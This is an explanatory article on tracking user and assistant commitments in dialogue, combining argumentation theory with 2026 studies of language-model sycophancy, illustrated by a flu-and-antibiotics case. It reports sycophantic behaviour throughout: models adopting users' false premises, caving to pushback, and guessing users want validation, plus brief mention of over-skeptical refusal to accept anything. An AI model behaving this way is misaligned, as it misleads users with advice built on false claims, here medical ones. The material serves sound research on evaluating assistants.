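# Separating user commitments from model commitments in conversational reasoning

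## How a user's claim becomes something the assistant relies on

Separating user commitments from model commitments means tracking which claims the user and the AI assistant each answer for in a conversation. The idea comes from argumentation theory, the study of how people reason with one another in dialogue. Theorists in that field give each party a commitment store, a running public record of what that party has asserted or conceded. The separation is useful for AI because people often mention something false while asking about something else. An assistant (a language model deployed to converse with users, such as ChatGPT or Claude) may then give advice that depends on the false claim, even though neither side discussed it.

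Suppose a user with the flu writes, "Since antibiotics shorten the flu, which one should I ask for?" and adds that the fever has lasted three days. The premise is wrong because influenza is a virus, and antibiotics do not work on viruses, according to *Treatment of Flu*, a page from the CDC, the US public health agency. The mistake is common. Shields, Epton and colleagues (2026), in *Public knowledge, beliefs and behaviours related to antimicrobial resistance and antibiotics*, reviewed studies from high-income countries, and in those that asked, an average of about 44% of people wrongly thought that antibiotics work on colds or flu. The assistant objects, and the user answers, "my doctor said the same." Some days later, the user reports a test that shows bacterial pneumonia.

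### One transcript for two speakers

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a conversation is one way of formatting that sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, describes the steps. The software stores the chat as a list of messages, each with text and a role: user, assistant, or system for the developer's instructions. A template turns the list into a single sequence, often with special markers that show who is speaking. It then usually adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without this last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

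In the basic setup, the model retains nothing from one reply to the next. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the whole conversation with every request. It also notes that developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's. OpenAI's developer documentation likewise describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless. Both companies can also store a conversation so that the developer sends only what is new. OpenAI's stored conversations hold messages, tool calls, tool outputs and other data, but storing a conversation does not add a list of the points on which the assistant has agreed with the user.

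Suppose the assistant answers the flu question with the names of two antibiotics. The next request will contain the user's words about antibiotics, followed by the two names. A developer cannot tell from this transcript whether the assistant accepted the user's premise or overlooked it, and the model writes its next reply from the same transcript. The model may well distinguish the two speakers internally, but it would take experiments to find out.

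Some products also remember a user across sessions by storing a profile or notes and adding them to the model's input along with the conversation. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, warns that such profiles can amplify a model's deference to the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured an effect of this kind across 14 models. When a matching user profile came directly before the question, the rate at which models agreed with something they should have corrected or qualified rose by about 7 percentage points. A stored note can also lose its origin. If the user's remark is saved as "antibiotics help with this patient's flu", the next reply starts from a sentence that no longer shows who said it.

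### Sycophancy and unsupported adoption

In language model research, sycophancy is a model's excessive tendency to agree with or defer to the user. Most of the dispute is over what counts as excessive. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is the tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition works when somebody knows the truth, but many conversations are about questions with no known answer.

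Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found no consistent definition. They then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they differed widely on which behaviours counted as sycophantic. This disagreement also affects measurement. Ye and colleagues point to one benchmark that ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested and another that ranks it as the least.

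*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact test. It counts a reply as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, such as a belief or an assumption, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift damages the reply's grounding in evidence, for instance because a premise goes unexamined. Warmth alone does not meet the test, and neither does a change of mind in response to new evidence.

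Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, object to the word "sycophancy". They argue that a sycophant flatters to gain an advantage, and a language model has no interests to advance. They prefer "complacency", and would measure it partly by how often a model accepts false premises without challenge. Ye and colleagues keep "sycophancy" as the name for a pattern in a model's outputs and assume nothing about intent. The choice of word matters for how people think about these systems, but it changes little about what an evaluator has to look for.

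Unsupported adoption, a narrower notion, occurs when an assistant comes to assert or rely on a user's claim without adequate reason. It happens at a particular point in a conversation, often in a sentence the reader can identify, whereas sycophancy is a tendency that shows up over many conversations. The two only partly overlap. Unprompted praise for the user's intelligence may be sycophantic, but it doesn't adopt any claim the user has made. And an adoption can lack support whether the model's training rewarded agreement or the model gives too much weight to any claim in front of it, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*.

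Shapira and colleagues judge whether a model had adequate reason to change its answer by the support available at the time, because the model has no answer key. By that standard, an assistant that adopts a user's lucky guess does so without support, while one that follows credible evidence has support even if its conclusion is wrong.

### Three forms of adoption

The assistant relies on a user's claim most plainly when it says the claim is true, as in "Yes, antibiotics will shorten your flu." Li and colleagues call this explicit answer alignment. It is easy to spot, and researchers have concentrated on cases like it. Ye and colleagues count 44 of the 70 papers as dealing with models that contradict a correct answer in the direction of the user's error, and only 11 as dealing with models that carry on without addressing a flawed premise.

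The assistant carries on when it names two antibiotics without comment. It has not said that antibiotics work on flu, but its answer is useless unless they do. Li and colleagues call this premise endorsement, and the best evidence on it is medical. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 patient questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians had responded by correcting an assumption and steering the patient to a different question. They put 100 of these to five models and scored each reply on whether it addressed any of the false assumptions and, separately, on whether it still supplied what the patient had asked for. GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of cases and supplied the requested information in 73%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 78% and 60%.

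Those numbers overlap, so GPT-5 must have done both things in at least 61 of the 100 cases. In one example, a 67-year-old woman on insulin has a red, stubbed toe and asks how best to take out a splinter. GPT-5 warned her not to remove it herself if the toe was red, then explained how to do it. Both companies have since released newer models. GPT-5 also served as the judge, though its verdicts matched those of physicians 93% of the time. An earlier test, *Cancer-Myth* (2025), found that no leading model of the day corrected more than 30% of the false presuppositions in patients' questions. The two tests are too different to treat the gap between 30% and 88% as a measure of progress. *MedRedFlag* adds that correcting a premise does not undo an answer that still depends on it. A reply that explains that antibiotics do nothing against viruses and then suggests asking for amoxicillin has still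 adopted the premise.

In the remaining form, which takes more than one turn, the assistant gives up a correct position for an incorrect one after the user pushes back. For example, the assistant correctly says that antibiotics do not treat influenza, the user replies that their doctor said they do, and the assistant apologises and agrees. Ye and colleagues had experts rate 24 behaviours for sycophancy, and this one got the highest rating. They also cite Anthropic's figures from real use, in which Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Li and colleagues call the behaviour stance instability and exclude revision in response to better evidence. Applying their definition to the influenza example requires deciding whether a doctor's opinion, as relayed by the user, is better evidence or only more pressure.

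### Four kinds of input

The claim that antibiotics shorten the flu is about medicine in general. The user has no special authority on it, and the assistant can check it against what it knows or can look up. The assistant should correct the claim and not base its advice on it. It should probably also mention antivirals, which do shorten the flu, by about a day according to the CDC. The user may have confused the two kinds of drug, and wants to get better sooner.

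A report of three days of fever is different because the assistant cannot check it and the user is the best witness, so it is sensible to accept the report and use it. The duration matters because antivirals work best when patients start them within two days of the first symptoms. By the third day they help most people less, though they can still help someone who is very ill or at higher risk. An assistant that set the fever aside as unverified would give worse advice. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues grade replies, they label personal experience that nobody outside can establish separately from factual claims that merely lack support. Sambara and colleagues warn that doubting what patients report can undermine their autonomy and trust.

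The user's authority over private facts has limits. In an example from *MedRedFlag*, a patient writes that a fitness ring showed a resting heart rate of 20 beats per minute. The physician replies that this does not sound like an accurate measurement, since the patient would be unresponsive at that rate. The patient knows what the ring displayed, and the physician can accept that without accepting that the reading was correct.

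"My doctor said the same" similarly offers a private fact, that a doctor said something, as support for the general claim. The assistant can believe that the conversation took place and still hold that antibiotics do not shorten the flu. The report deserves some weight, since the doctor may have examined the patient, but doctors sometimes give antibiotics for flu when they should not. In *Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory illnesses in outpatient settings*, Santiago, Devinney and colleagues (2026) linked insurance and pharmacy records for about 3.5 million visits in New York City and found that 2.6% of the visits for influenza led to an inappropriate antibiotic. Alternatively, the doctor may have suspected a bacterial infection on top of the flu. *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing for Acute Respiratory Infections During Influenza Seasons* notes that antibiotics may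 then be appropriate, though such infections probably accompany only a minority of flu cases. The user may also have heard "you might need an antibiotic" and remembered something broader. The assistant should stand by its correction and ask what the doctor prescribed and for which illness.

The patient then develops bacterial pneumonia. The American Lung Association's *Treating Community-Acquired Bacterial Pneumonia* explains that this infection can be treated with antibiotics, so the assistant should change its advice. If it keeps saying that antibiotics will not help, it fails to use what the user has told it, which for this patient would be a more dangerous mistake than accepting the original claim. But the original claim is still false, because antibiotics act on the bacteria and do nothing to the influenza virus. If the assistant writes "you were right all along," it retracts a true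 statement about influenza along with the outdated advice.

The user typed both the test result and the doctor's remark, but the two differ in content. The test result concerns this patient's own condition and is consistent with medical knowledge, since influenza makes bacterial infection more likely. The user offered the doctor's remark to support a general claim that contradicts medical knowledge.

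### The question about separate records

A good assistant would handle all four inputs well, but with only a transcript, it has to work out again at every turn what it has accepted and why. A commitment store for each party would record this. The claim about antibiotics would go in the user's record, and would enter the assistant's only once something justified adding it. Does keeping separate records help to build a good assistant, to test one, both, or neither?

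There are reasons to doubt both points. Sambara and colleagues gave the models a list of the false assumptions in each question, which is close to giving them the disputed part of the user's record. The list reduced how often Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the unsuitable information from 60% of cases to 33%, and how often GPT-5 did so from 73% to 60%, so models evidently do not always follow a record they can read. As for testing, a record of who holds which claim does not show whether the assistant had adequate reason to accept it. *MedRedFlag* does not count the cases in which a model corrects a patient who was right, so an assistant that disputed everything and answered nothing could score very well on it. Models can become too skeptical in practice, since Shapira and colleagues found that instructions meant to make models defer less to users also made them less willing to accept claims from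 reliable sources.

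## Commitment as a public record and the rules that fill each store

The idea of a separate record for each speaker goes back to the philosopher and computer scientist Charles Hamblin. His book *Fallacies* (1970) surveys the history of faulty argument and, in the chapter "Formal Dialectic", sets out rules for simple dialogues between two people. Some faults in reasoning only show up in dialogue. For example, someone who begs the question asks the other side to grant the very point in dispute, and nobody can detect this without knowing what the other side has already granted.

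Jim Mackenzie joined Hamblin's seminar in 1968 and later built his own dialogue system. Mackenzie (2011), in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, argues that fallacies were mainly an illustration, and that Hamblin's larger aim was to understand logic through what people may say to each other. Hamblin's 1971 paper "Mathematical Models of Dialogue" treats a dialogue as a numbered sequence of moves, each of which pairs a participant with a form of words. Rules determine which sequences are legal. For example, if one participant asks whether p is true, the dialogue stays legal only if the other answers "p", "not p" or "I'm not sure".

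Walton (2011) quotes the 1971 paper's definition of commitment in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*. Under that definition, which does not mention belief, a speaker becomes committed to a statement by making it, by agreeing to it when someone else makes it, or by making or agreeing to other statements from which it clearly follows.

### Why the record leaves out beliefs

Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, argues that commitment is not a state of mind but something others infer from what a person says and does. He uses an old textbook example, the question "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" The question is a trap if the person has never admitted to cheating, but it may be reasonable if she admitted it five minutes ago under cross-examination. One can tell which it is from the earlier exchanges, without considering either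 party's private beliefs. Similarly, the flu question from the previous section, "Which antibiotic should I ask for?", is loaded unless the assistant has already agreed that an antibiotic would help.

There is also a technical reason to keep commitment and belief apart. Hamblin's stores are finite lists, but a store defined as everything that follows from the speaker's beliefs would be infinite as soon as it held anything, because every statement has infinitely many logical consequences (p implies "p or q", "p or r" and so on). Woods and Walton (1978) set that definition aside for this reason in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*. Hamblin also did not require the lists to be consistent. Such a rule would assume that people can detect even very remote consequences of what they have said.

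In ordinary talk, a speaker can believe a claim without being committed to it, or the reverse. Van der Leer (2026), in *Commitments, beliefs and expectations in conversation*, describes a market seller in Marrakech who says a souvenir costs 100 dirham. Buyer and seller both know this is an opening offer, and neither believes the figure. A person can also say "I won't say that the elections were rigged. But I still believe it", admitting to a belief while refusing to answer for the claim.

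Walton's argument is convincing on the question it addresses, which is whether one party may build on something the other has said. It doesn't show that belief is unimportant. A record of public statements cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, and someone who is deciding whether to trust a speaker will want to know which it was. For software, though, leaving belief out is convenient. Moore and Hobbes (1996), in *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories*, wanted to build a computer tutor that could debate with students, and they compared the store to a slate that anyone can inspect. They also took up Mackenzie's point that a machine could then argue without anybody having to grant that it has beliefs. (Whether a language model can have commitments in the full sense is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

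### Hamblin's five moves

The user's store, U, and the assistant's store, A, are sets of statements. The user adds p to U by stating it, which gives U ∪ {p}, and removes p by withdrawing it, which gives U \ {p}. The table gives the effect of each of the five moves in Hamblin's "Why-Because system with questions" when the user makes it, following the rules as Woods and Walton restate them. When the assistant makes the move, U and A swap roles in the table.

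| The user's move | User's store U | Assistant's store A |
|---|---|---|
| "Statement p" | gains p | gains p, unless the assistant's next move denies p or declares no commitment to it; "Why p?" postpones the entry |
| "Question p, q?" | gains "p or q" | gains "p or q", unless the assistant denies it or declares no commitment to it |
| "Why p?" | no change | gains p, unless the assistant denies p or declares no commitment to it |
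| "No commitment p" | loses p | no change |
| "Resolve p" | no change | loses p or "not p" when the assistant replies |

Both stores also hold the system's axioms from the start, and neither party can withdraw or challenge those.

The rule for questions fits the flu case closely. A user who asks, "Should I get amoxicillin or azithromycin?" takes on the statement that one of the two is right. An assistant that answers "amoxicillin" takes on the same statement along with its answer. An assistant that says it doesn't know which is better also adds "one or the other" to its store, even though it hasn't committed to either drug individually. To keep that statement out, the assistant has to reject the pair, for instance by saying that neither will help.

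A party who says "Why p?" is asking the other party to support p. The other party can give up p or offer a reason, which consists of two statements, some t and the link "if t, then p". The challenge also puts p into the store of the person challenged. Normally p is there already, because people challenge what others have said, so the rule has more effect when the assistant has said nothing about p. If the user opens with "Why do antibiotics shorten the flu?" and the assistant starts explaining, the assistant becomes committed at that moment to the false claim that they do.

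"Resolve p" deals with contradictions. If one party's store holds both p and "not p", which is allowed, the other party can point this out, and the first must then drop one. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) gives an example in which somebody says "No, I never answer a question", agrees that this was an answer to a question, and revises the claim to "Well, sometimes."

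### Silence counts as agreement

The entry for "Statement p" in the assistant's column is important to the whole proposal. In Hamblin's system, a statement goes into the hearer's store as well as the speaker's unless the hearer objects immediately. The 1971 definition refers to agreeing to what someone else has said, but under the 1970 rules, changing the subject has the same effect as agreeing.

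Mackenzie's 1979 system, DC, goes further. In the slightly amended version that Moore and Hobbes summarise, both stores start empty and a statement by either party goes into both, whatever the hearer does next. A hearer who disagrees must then remove it by withdrawing it or asking "Why p?". Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003), in *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*, trace the phrase for this policy, "silence means assent", to Mackenzie (1979), in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems*.

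Separate stores for the user and the assistant therefore do not prevent silent adoption. Under either set of rules, an assistant that ignores the claim about antibiotics ends up with the claim in its own store. By those rules, the record would accurately show the assistant agreeing with the user.

*Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) describes a later system with the same default and explains it by noting that we mostly believe what people say. Conversation would also be very slow if every remark needed an explicit "I accept that." Hamblin did not claim that the rules described real conversations. Mackenzie quotes him describing the formal method as setting up "simple systems of precise but not necessarily realistic rules" and studying the dialogues they allow.

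Yuan and colleagues studied DC in this way, with two programs that debated capital punishment and a third that refereed. The debaters chose at random among candidate moves, and the referee rejected any that broke DC's rules. Over four debates they made 258 legal moves, of which the researchers judged 19 to be fallacious. The referee intervened 35 times, and in 24 of these the researchers thought it had banned something reasonable. These counts show what the rules permit, but they are a poor guide to how often such trouble would arise in practice, because random players blunder more often than people would.

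One of DC's faults matters a good deal for assistants. In one debate, Simon said that capital punishment was acceptable, and Chris said that it was not. Simon then demanded that Chris resolve the contradiction in his position. Chris had never contradicted himself, but DC had copied Simon's statement into Chris's store, and Chris's denial did not remove it. Similarly, in the flu case, the user says that antibiotics shorten the flu, the assistant says that they do not, and DC lists both claims under the assistant's name. Under the rules, the user could then fairly demand that the assistant resolve the contradiction.

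DC also forbids anyone to state what is already in both stores, a rule meant to prevent pointless repetition. Chris was once asked whether capital punishment was acceptable when both stores already contained both "yes" and "no". The referee rejected each answer in turn, until Chris said he was not sure. If a premise was adopted silently, the ban stops both parties from stating it again, although either can still question or withdraw it. A developer would hardly want this rule in an assistant, because unexamined premises need to come up again.

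Yuan and colleagues' repair, a system named DE, splits each store into a list of what the party has asserted and a list of what it has conceded by not objecting. If a party asserts "not p", DE removes p from that party's concessions, so Chris no longer looks inconsistent. But DE still treats silence as concession. In the researchers' three test debates with DE, all three demands to resolve a contradiction had a similar fault. In the one they print, Simon looked inconsistent only because he had not reacted when Chris disagreed with him. The researchers suggest allowing such demands only against assertions. For someone auditing an assistant, the split would at least show which of the user's claims the assistant had conceded by not objecting.

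### Requiring an explicit concession

One can also reverse the default and keep a claim out of the hearer's store until the hearer accepts it. *Commitment in Dialogue* (Walton and Krabbe, 1995) suggests this rule by treating concession as a separate move. In Krabbe's later summary of the book, one party asks "Do you concede q?" and the other replies "Concession q". In his example, Peter claims that the fine skating weather will hold, and asks Olga whether she would agree that the almanac is right. Because she says yes, Peter may use the almanac in his argument.

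Caminada, in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, lists what each party's store contains during a dialogue of this type. A proponent claims that there will be a tax relief next year, the opponent asks why, and the proponent replies that politicians have promised it. The opponent's store is empty until the opponent says "OK, sounds convincing". This adds only the claim that there will be a tax relief. The claim that politicians promised it remains in the proponent's store alone. Caminada remarks in passing that it would be odd for one party's utterance to create a commitment for the other, but every statement in DC does this.

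The difference shows up in an exchange of three turns. Let p be the claim that antibiotics shorten the flu.

| Turn | Hamblin's rules | DC | Explicit concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User: "Antibiotics shorten the flu." | p waits for the assistant's next move | p enters A | p stays out of A |
| 2. Assistant: "Rest, and drink plenty of water." | p enters A | p remains in A | p stays out of A |
| 3. User: "So I should ask my doctor for some." | the user argues from a shared premise | the user argues from a shared premise | the user argues from a premise that only the user holds |

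The assistant says the same harmless thing in all three columns, but the rules change what happens if it wants to object at turn 4. Under Hamblin's rules or DC, it has to take back something it has apparently agreed to, and the user can reasonably complain that it should have objected earlier. Under explicit concession, it has nothing to take back, and the user still has to argue for p.

If p is instead "I have had a fever for three days," the silent default works well. The fever goes on the record at once, and the assistant can use it when the conversation turns to antivirals. If the rules require an explicit concession, the fever stays off the assistant's record until the assistant acknowledges it. An assistant that never does so can keep advising the patient as if the illness had begun that morning. Each default therefore handles only one of the two inputs correctly. The rules treat both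 inputs the same way because they depend on the type of move and, axioms aside, ignore the statement's content.

Hamblin's system also lets a party refuse every commitment. Walton observes in a 1993 paper that a participant could keep answering "No commitment" to every question. An assistant that did this would have the opposite problem from sycophancy, because it would be unwilling to learn anything from the user. If silence also keeps a claim out of the assistant's commitment store, the assistant could do the same thing without explicitly refusing.

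Explicit concession has a more serious problem. The assistant that names two antibiotics without comment relies on p, but its store does not contain p because it has conceded nothing. A record of explicit concessions would miss nearly all adoption of this kind, so an evaluator who relied on the record would find no fault with the assistant.

Walton addresses such problems by dividing each store into a "light side" of commitments that a party has expressed and a "dark side" of commitments that others can only infer, partly from how the party acts. In formal games that Walton describes, the penalty for denying a dark-side commitment is that it moves to the light side, where the opponent can use it as a premise. By this reasoning, an assistant that recommends amoxicillin for the flu has a dark-side commitment to the claim that antibiotics help, even if it has never said so.

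Inferences of this kind can go wrong. Walton discusses critics who said that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, could not consistently propose a large public health-care system, since conservatives oppose expanding government. The foundation's defenders replied that theirs was a "progressive conservatism". It is hard to say who was right about what conservatism commits a person to. The case of the two antibiotics is much clearer, though the assistant might have had a bacterial complication in mind. Walton suggests asking the other party directly, which an evaluator can do more easily with an assistant than with a think tank.

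A narrower rule covers loaded questions without guessing at anyone's outlook. Walton suggests that if a question takes something for granted and the respondent says yes without qualification, that assumption goes into the respondent's store. Hamblin's rule for questions likewise commits an assistant that picks one of the drugs on offer to what the question assumes. A designer could therefore require explicit concession for plain statements and still hold the assistant to whatever its answers depend on. That combination would cover the two antibiotics but not the advice about rest and water. It also would not cover the fever, which needs a rule about when to accept what a user reports.

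### Quoting, supposing and repeating

People often utter a claim without committing to it, most simply by quoting someone. "My doctor said the same" adds only a report of the doctor's remark to the user's store. Quotation causes trouble when it serves as a reason. Suppose the assistant has asked "Why?", which postpones the entry of p into its own store, and the user replies with the doctor's remark. Under Hamblin's rules, the reply has two parts, the remark and the link "if my doctor said it, then it is true". If the assistant then turns to paracetamol, it tacitly accepts the reason, and p enters its store one exchange later than it would have without the question.

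The assistant can do better by splitting the reply into its premises. Krabbe does this with a version of the skating example in which Peter says, "According to John the almanac says so." The argument has one explicit premise, that John says this about the almanac, and two hidden ones, that John is right about the almanac and that the almanac is right about the weather. In the flu case, the hidden premises are that the user has reported the doctor correctly and that the doctor is right about influenza. If the assistant records these as separate entries, it can challenge the medical claim without challenging the user's report.

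Supposing is harder to express because none of the five moves means "suppose". The nearest equivalent is a conditional. If the assistant says, "If antibiotics shortened the flu, they would have to act on a virus", only the whole conditional goes into its store. Caminada has a more elaborate move for arguing from another person's premises, written "but then", which means roughly "if you hold this, then you also hold that". It commits the speaker only to a claim about the hearer's position. In symbols, the assistant's store gains "q is in U" but not q. Socrates argued like this, drawing out what followed from other people's views without endorsing any of it. When Caminada rewrites such an exchange with the moves available in DC, the questioner has to concede the original claim before drawing consequences from it, and so becomes committed to the view under attack.

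Pretence is closely related to supposing. Van der Leer mentions an actor playing Claudius in *Hamlet* who tells the audience, "I am the king of Denmark." Nobody will hold the actor to this after the performance. When a user asks an assistant to write dialogue for a quack doctor, the quack's opinions belong to the character, and a record that attributed them to the assistant would be useless for testing. The record needs to mark where the fiction starts and stops.

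Repetition is the most awkward case, because the words may not show what the speaker is doing. Before answering, an assistant might write, "So you have had a fever for three days, and antibiotics shorten the flu." It may be checking that it has understood, or it may be agreeing. Moore and Hobbes count it as a strength of dialogue systems like DC that commitments depend only on the type of move, so the computer never has to work out what a speaker intends. But they expected users to choose their moves from a menu. When an assistant and its user type freely, someone has to decide which move a sentence amounts to before the rules can apply. The summary puts the false claim about antibiotics into the assistant's store if it is read as a plain statement, but adds only a fact about the user if it is read as "you think that antibiotics shorten the flu". The assistant could remove the doubt by writing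 "you think". If it doesn't, its next sentence will often settle the matter, since an assistant that was only checking has no reason to suggest a dose.

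## Asserting, conceding, presuming and retracting

Under Hamblin's rules, a statement is either in a party's store or out of it, but people make finer distinctions. A witness who says that the traffic light was red has to back this up under questioning, whereas a lawyer who says "fine, let's say it was red" has only allowed the argument to continue. Krabbe, whose paper on retraction is the source of the skating examples, classifies commitments by whether their holders must defend the claim if someone challenges it, whether they can take it back, and whether they need a reason to.

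### Assertions and three kinds of concession

An assertion carries a burden of proof, so whoever makes it must argue for it or give it up when challenged. Someone who merely concedes a claim lets the other party use it as a premise without having to defend it. Every assertion is also a concession, since someone who argues from a claim must let the other side argue from it too. Krabbe then divides mere concessions by how hard they are to withdraw.

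| Commitment | Must the holder defend it? | Can the holder withdraw it? | Does withdrawing it require a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Yes | Yes | No, but other withdrawals may have to follow |
| Presumption | No | Yes | Yes |
| Free concession | No | Yes, in the looser kinds of discussion | No |
| Fixed concession | No | Not within the same dialogue | Does not arise |

A presumption is harder to drop than an assertion because withdrawing it takes away a premise that the other party was entitled to count on. Someone who withdraws an assertion under questioning is giving in, and as Krabbe points out, nobody has to justify giving in.

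Some fixed concessions are axioms, which both parties agree to keep for the whole dialogue. A party that rejects one has in effect left the dialogue. Krabbe suggests that principles of medicine could serve as axioms in a medical discussion, but an assistant cannot treat them as axioms unless the user has agreed to them. A user who believes that antibiotics shorten the flu has not agreed that antibiotics do nothing to viruses, so the assistant has to assert this and be ready to explain it.

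### Who owes whom a reason

In the skating example from the previous section, Olga agrees with Peter that the almanac is right. In Krabbe's version, Peter then asks, "Why do you think so?" The question is out of place because Olga never claimed that the almanac was right. She let Peter use it, perhaps on trust, and his request was the only reason she needed. Krabbe calls the question a subtle straw man because it treats her as the defender of a view she only conceded. A user would make the same mistake by writing "Assume for a moment that my doctor is right" and then demanding the assistant's evidence that the doctor is right.

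Presumptions work differently, because whoever doubts one can be asked to justify the doubt. Wilma says that the weather will hold because that is the forecast in the almanac, and Bruce answers, "So what?" Wilma replies, "You usually trust the almanac. Why not in this case?" If they both normally trust it, Bruce now has to give a reason. The user with the flu could similarly say, "You usually tell people to listen to their doctor. Why not now?" The assistant would then have to justify its doubt, which it can do by pointing out that influenza is a virus. That reason defeats the presumption for this claim but not for the doctor's other advice.

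Krabbe is less sure about free concessions. In another version, Olga says "So what?", granting that the almanac forecasts fine weather and questioning only whether the almanac is any good. When Peter defends the almanac, she says, "Perhaps it isn't in the almanac." The rules of a strict discussion would forbid this, while looser rules might let her take back what she conceded freely. The looser rules are better for a user seeking advice, because the assistant needs to know when someone who said "three days" then says "actually, it was four."

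### What a withdrawal takes with it

Withdrawing one claim can make others irrelevant. In the version where Peter relies on John's report of the almanac, Olga asks what good the almanac is. Peter admits that it may not be much good and points to some weather reports instead. Olga then asks whether John can be trusted. John's reliability no longer matters, because Peter has abandoned the only argument that relied on him.

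To prevent such detours, Krabbe uses a rule from *Commitment in Dialogue* called internal stability adjustment. It applies when a party withdraws one of its own reasons, and it works like this:

1. The party loses the reason itself, in this case that the almanac is right.
2. It loses the reasons that worked together with that one in the same argument. Peter loses both "John says that the almanac says so" and "what John says is right".
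3. It loses any reasons it gave in support of the withdrawn one.
4. The same steps then apply to each reason lost in this way, until nothing more has to go.

Peter keeps his conclusion about the weather, which now rests on the weather reports.

As first written, the rule removed too much. Krabbe accepted a correction from Chris Reed, who had responded to the paper in *Commentary on Krabbe* (1999). The second step should apply only to linked reasons, which support a conclusion jointly, and not to independent reasons, each of which supports it alone. Suppose the assistant advises the user to call a doctor because the fever has lasted three days, and also because the user has asthma. The user then explains that their brother has asthma and they don't. The fever is still a reason to call, but the uncorrected rule would remove it too.

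Even with Reed's correction, the rule gives a bad result when the user develops pneumonia. Before the test, the assistant argued that antibiotics would not help because the user's illness was viral and antibiotics do nothing to viruses. The test refutes the first reason. When the assistant withdraws it, the rule also removes the linked reason, which is still true, and leaves the conclusion, which is now dangerous. An assistant should keep the linked reason and withdraw the conclusion. The rule does make sense in a debate, where a speaker who loses one argument may look for another for the same thesis.

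An assistant's record should mark the statement about viruses as still held but no longer used in this argument. Krabbe's scheme allows something similar, because a party can withdraw a statement as an assertion but keep it as a concession. Software should also flag any conclusion in the record that has lost its support.

A second rule, external stability adjustment, deals with the other party's arguments. A party that concedes all the premises of an argument, including the hidden ones, must also concede the conclusion. A party that rejects the conclusion must therefore reject at least one premise. If the other party had argued for that premise, the rejecting party must also reject at least one of the reasons given for it, and so on down the chain.

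Olga does this in another almanac dialogue. Peter says that the almanac forecasts fine weather, and that he knows this from John. Olga replies, "I see," which grants that John told him so. Peter asks whether she now agrees about the weather. She doesn't want to, and can doubt either that the almanac is right or that it says what Peter claims. She picks the second. But Peter supported that claim with John's word, so she also has to doubt either that John said it or that John is right. She asks, "What exactly did John say?", which takes back what she had granted.

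This rule helps when an assistant is too polite to dispute a user's argument. Suppose the user argues, "My doctor said antibiotics shorten the flu, so I should ask for some," and the assistant replies, "It's good to listen to your doctor, but I wouldn't ask for them." The reply rejects the conclusion without disputing the argument. The rule requires the assistant to identify the premise it rejects, which is that the doctor is right about influenza. The rule also helps with the outdated advice about pneumonia. If the user argues from the test result that antibiotics will now help, the assistant has no premise to reject, so it must accept the conclusion and retract its earlier advice.

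Everyday arguments are often looser than the rule assumes. An assistant can accept that doctors are usually right about flu treatment and that this doctor recommended antibiotics, yet still reject the recommendation, because "usually" allows for exceptions. In that case, it is better for the assistant to treat the doctor's reliability as a presumption and explain why it fails here.

Some recent software omits these adjustments. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) specifies a system in which a language model updates each speaker's list of commitments. When a speaker retracts a claim, only that claim is removed, and the premises offered in its support stay on the list. (Retracting one's opening claim ends the dialogue.) In a long conversation, such a list would accumulate premises from arguments the speaker had abandoned.

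### Commitments that nobody has stated

The commitments in Krabbe's table are all on what Walton calls the light side, meaning that they are openly expressed. Others have to infer dark-side commitments, and even the person who holds them may not know about them. Walton imagines a man named Smith who has often told his wife that family comes before work. One day their daughter falls ill at day care, and Smith argues that he should stay in his business meeting. His wife can fairly object that his conduct suggests a commitment to his job that contradicts what he has told her.

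Walton thinks that revealing such commitments is one of the main benefits of discussion, and compares it to the way Socrates helped people work out their own views. Krabbe adds a rule that makes them hard to withdraw. In one dialogue, Olga questions the almanac, and Peter protests that she has always said she trusted it completely. "OK," she says, "I really adore the almanac." The almanac's reliability then becomes a principle, a fixed concession that she cannot withdraw for the rest of the dialogue.

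An assistant should not apply this rule to its users. Peter knows what Olga has said in the past, and she confirms it, whereas an assistant may have only a few lines of text. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked language models to write down what they assumed about the people who wrote various messages. On requests for personal advice, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation", which appeared in 12 to 16% of responses. A guess about what a user wants is different from a claim the user must answer for, but a model that guesses at a user's unstated opinions has to go beyond the text in the same way.

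Cheng and colleagues found that the more a model assumed the user was right, the more its reply tended to accept potentially flawed premises, with a correlation of 0.47. Gemini gave the user the maximum score for being right on a *Cancer-Myth* question about plans after a colostomy, although that benchmark consists of questions with false premises.

Models also vary. *Social Priors* (2026) tested five versions of a model for a related link, between what the model assumes about users and how much emotional validation it gives them. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.35 in four versions and about zero in the fifth. Cheng and colleagues had reported a higher average, 0.62, for a similar comparison.

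Cheng and colleagues found that asking a model for its assumptions could make its next reply more sycophantic than usual. A developer who adds a list of the user's supposed opinions to the model's input may therefore also make its replies more sycophantic.

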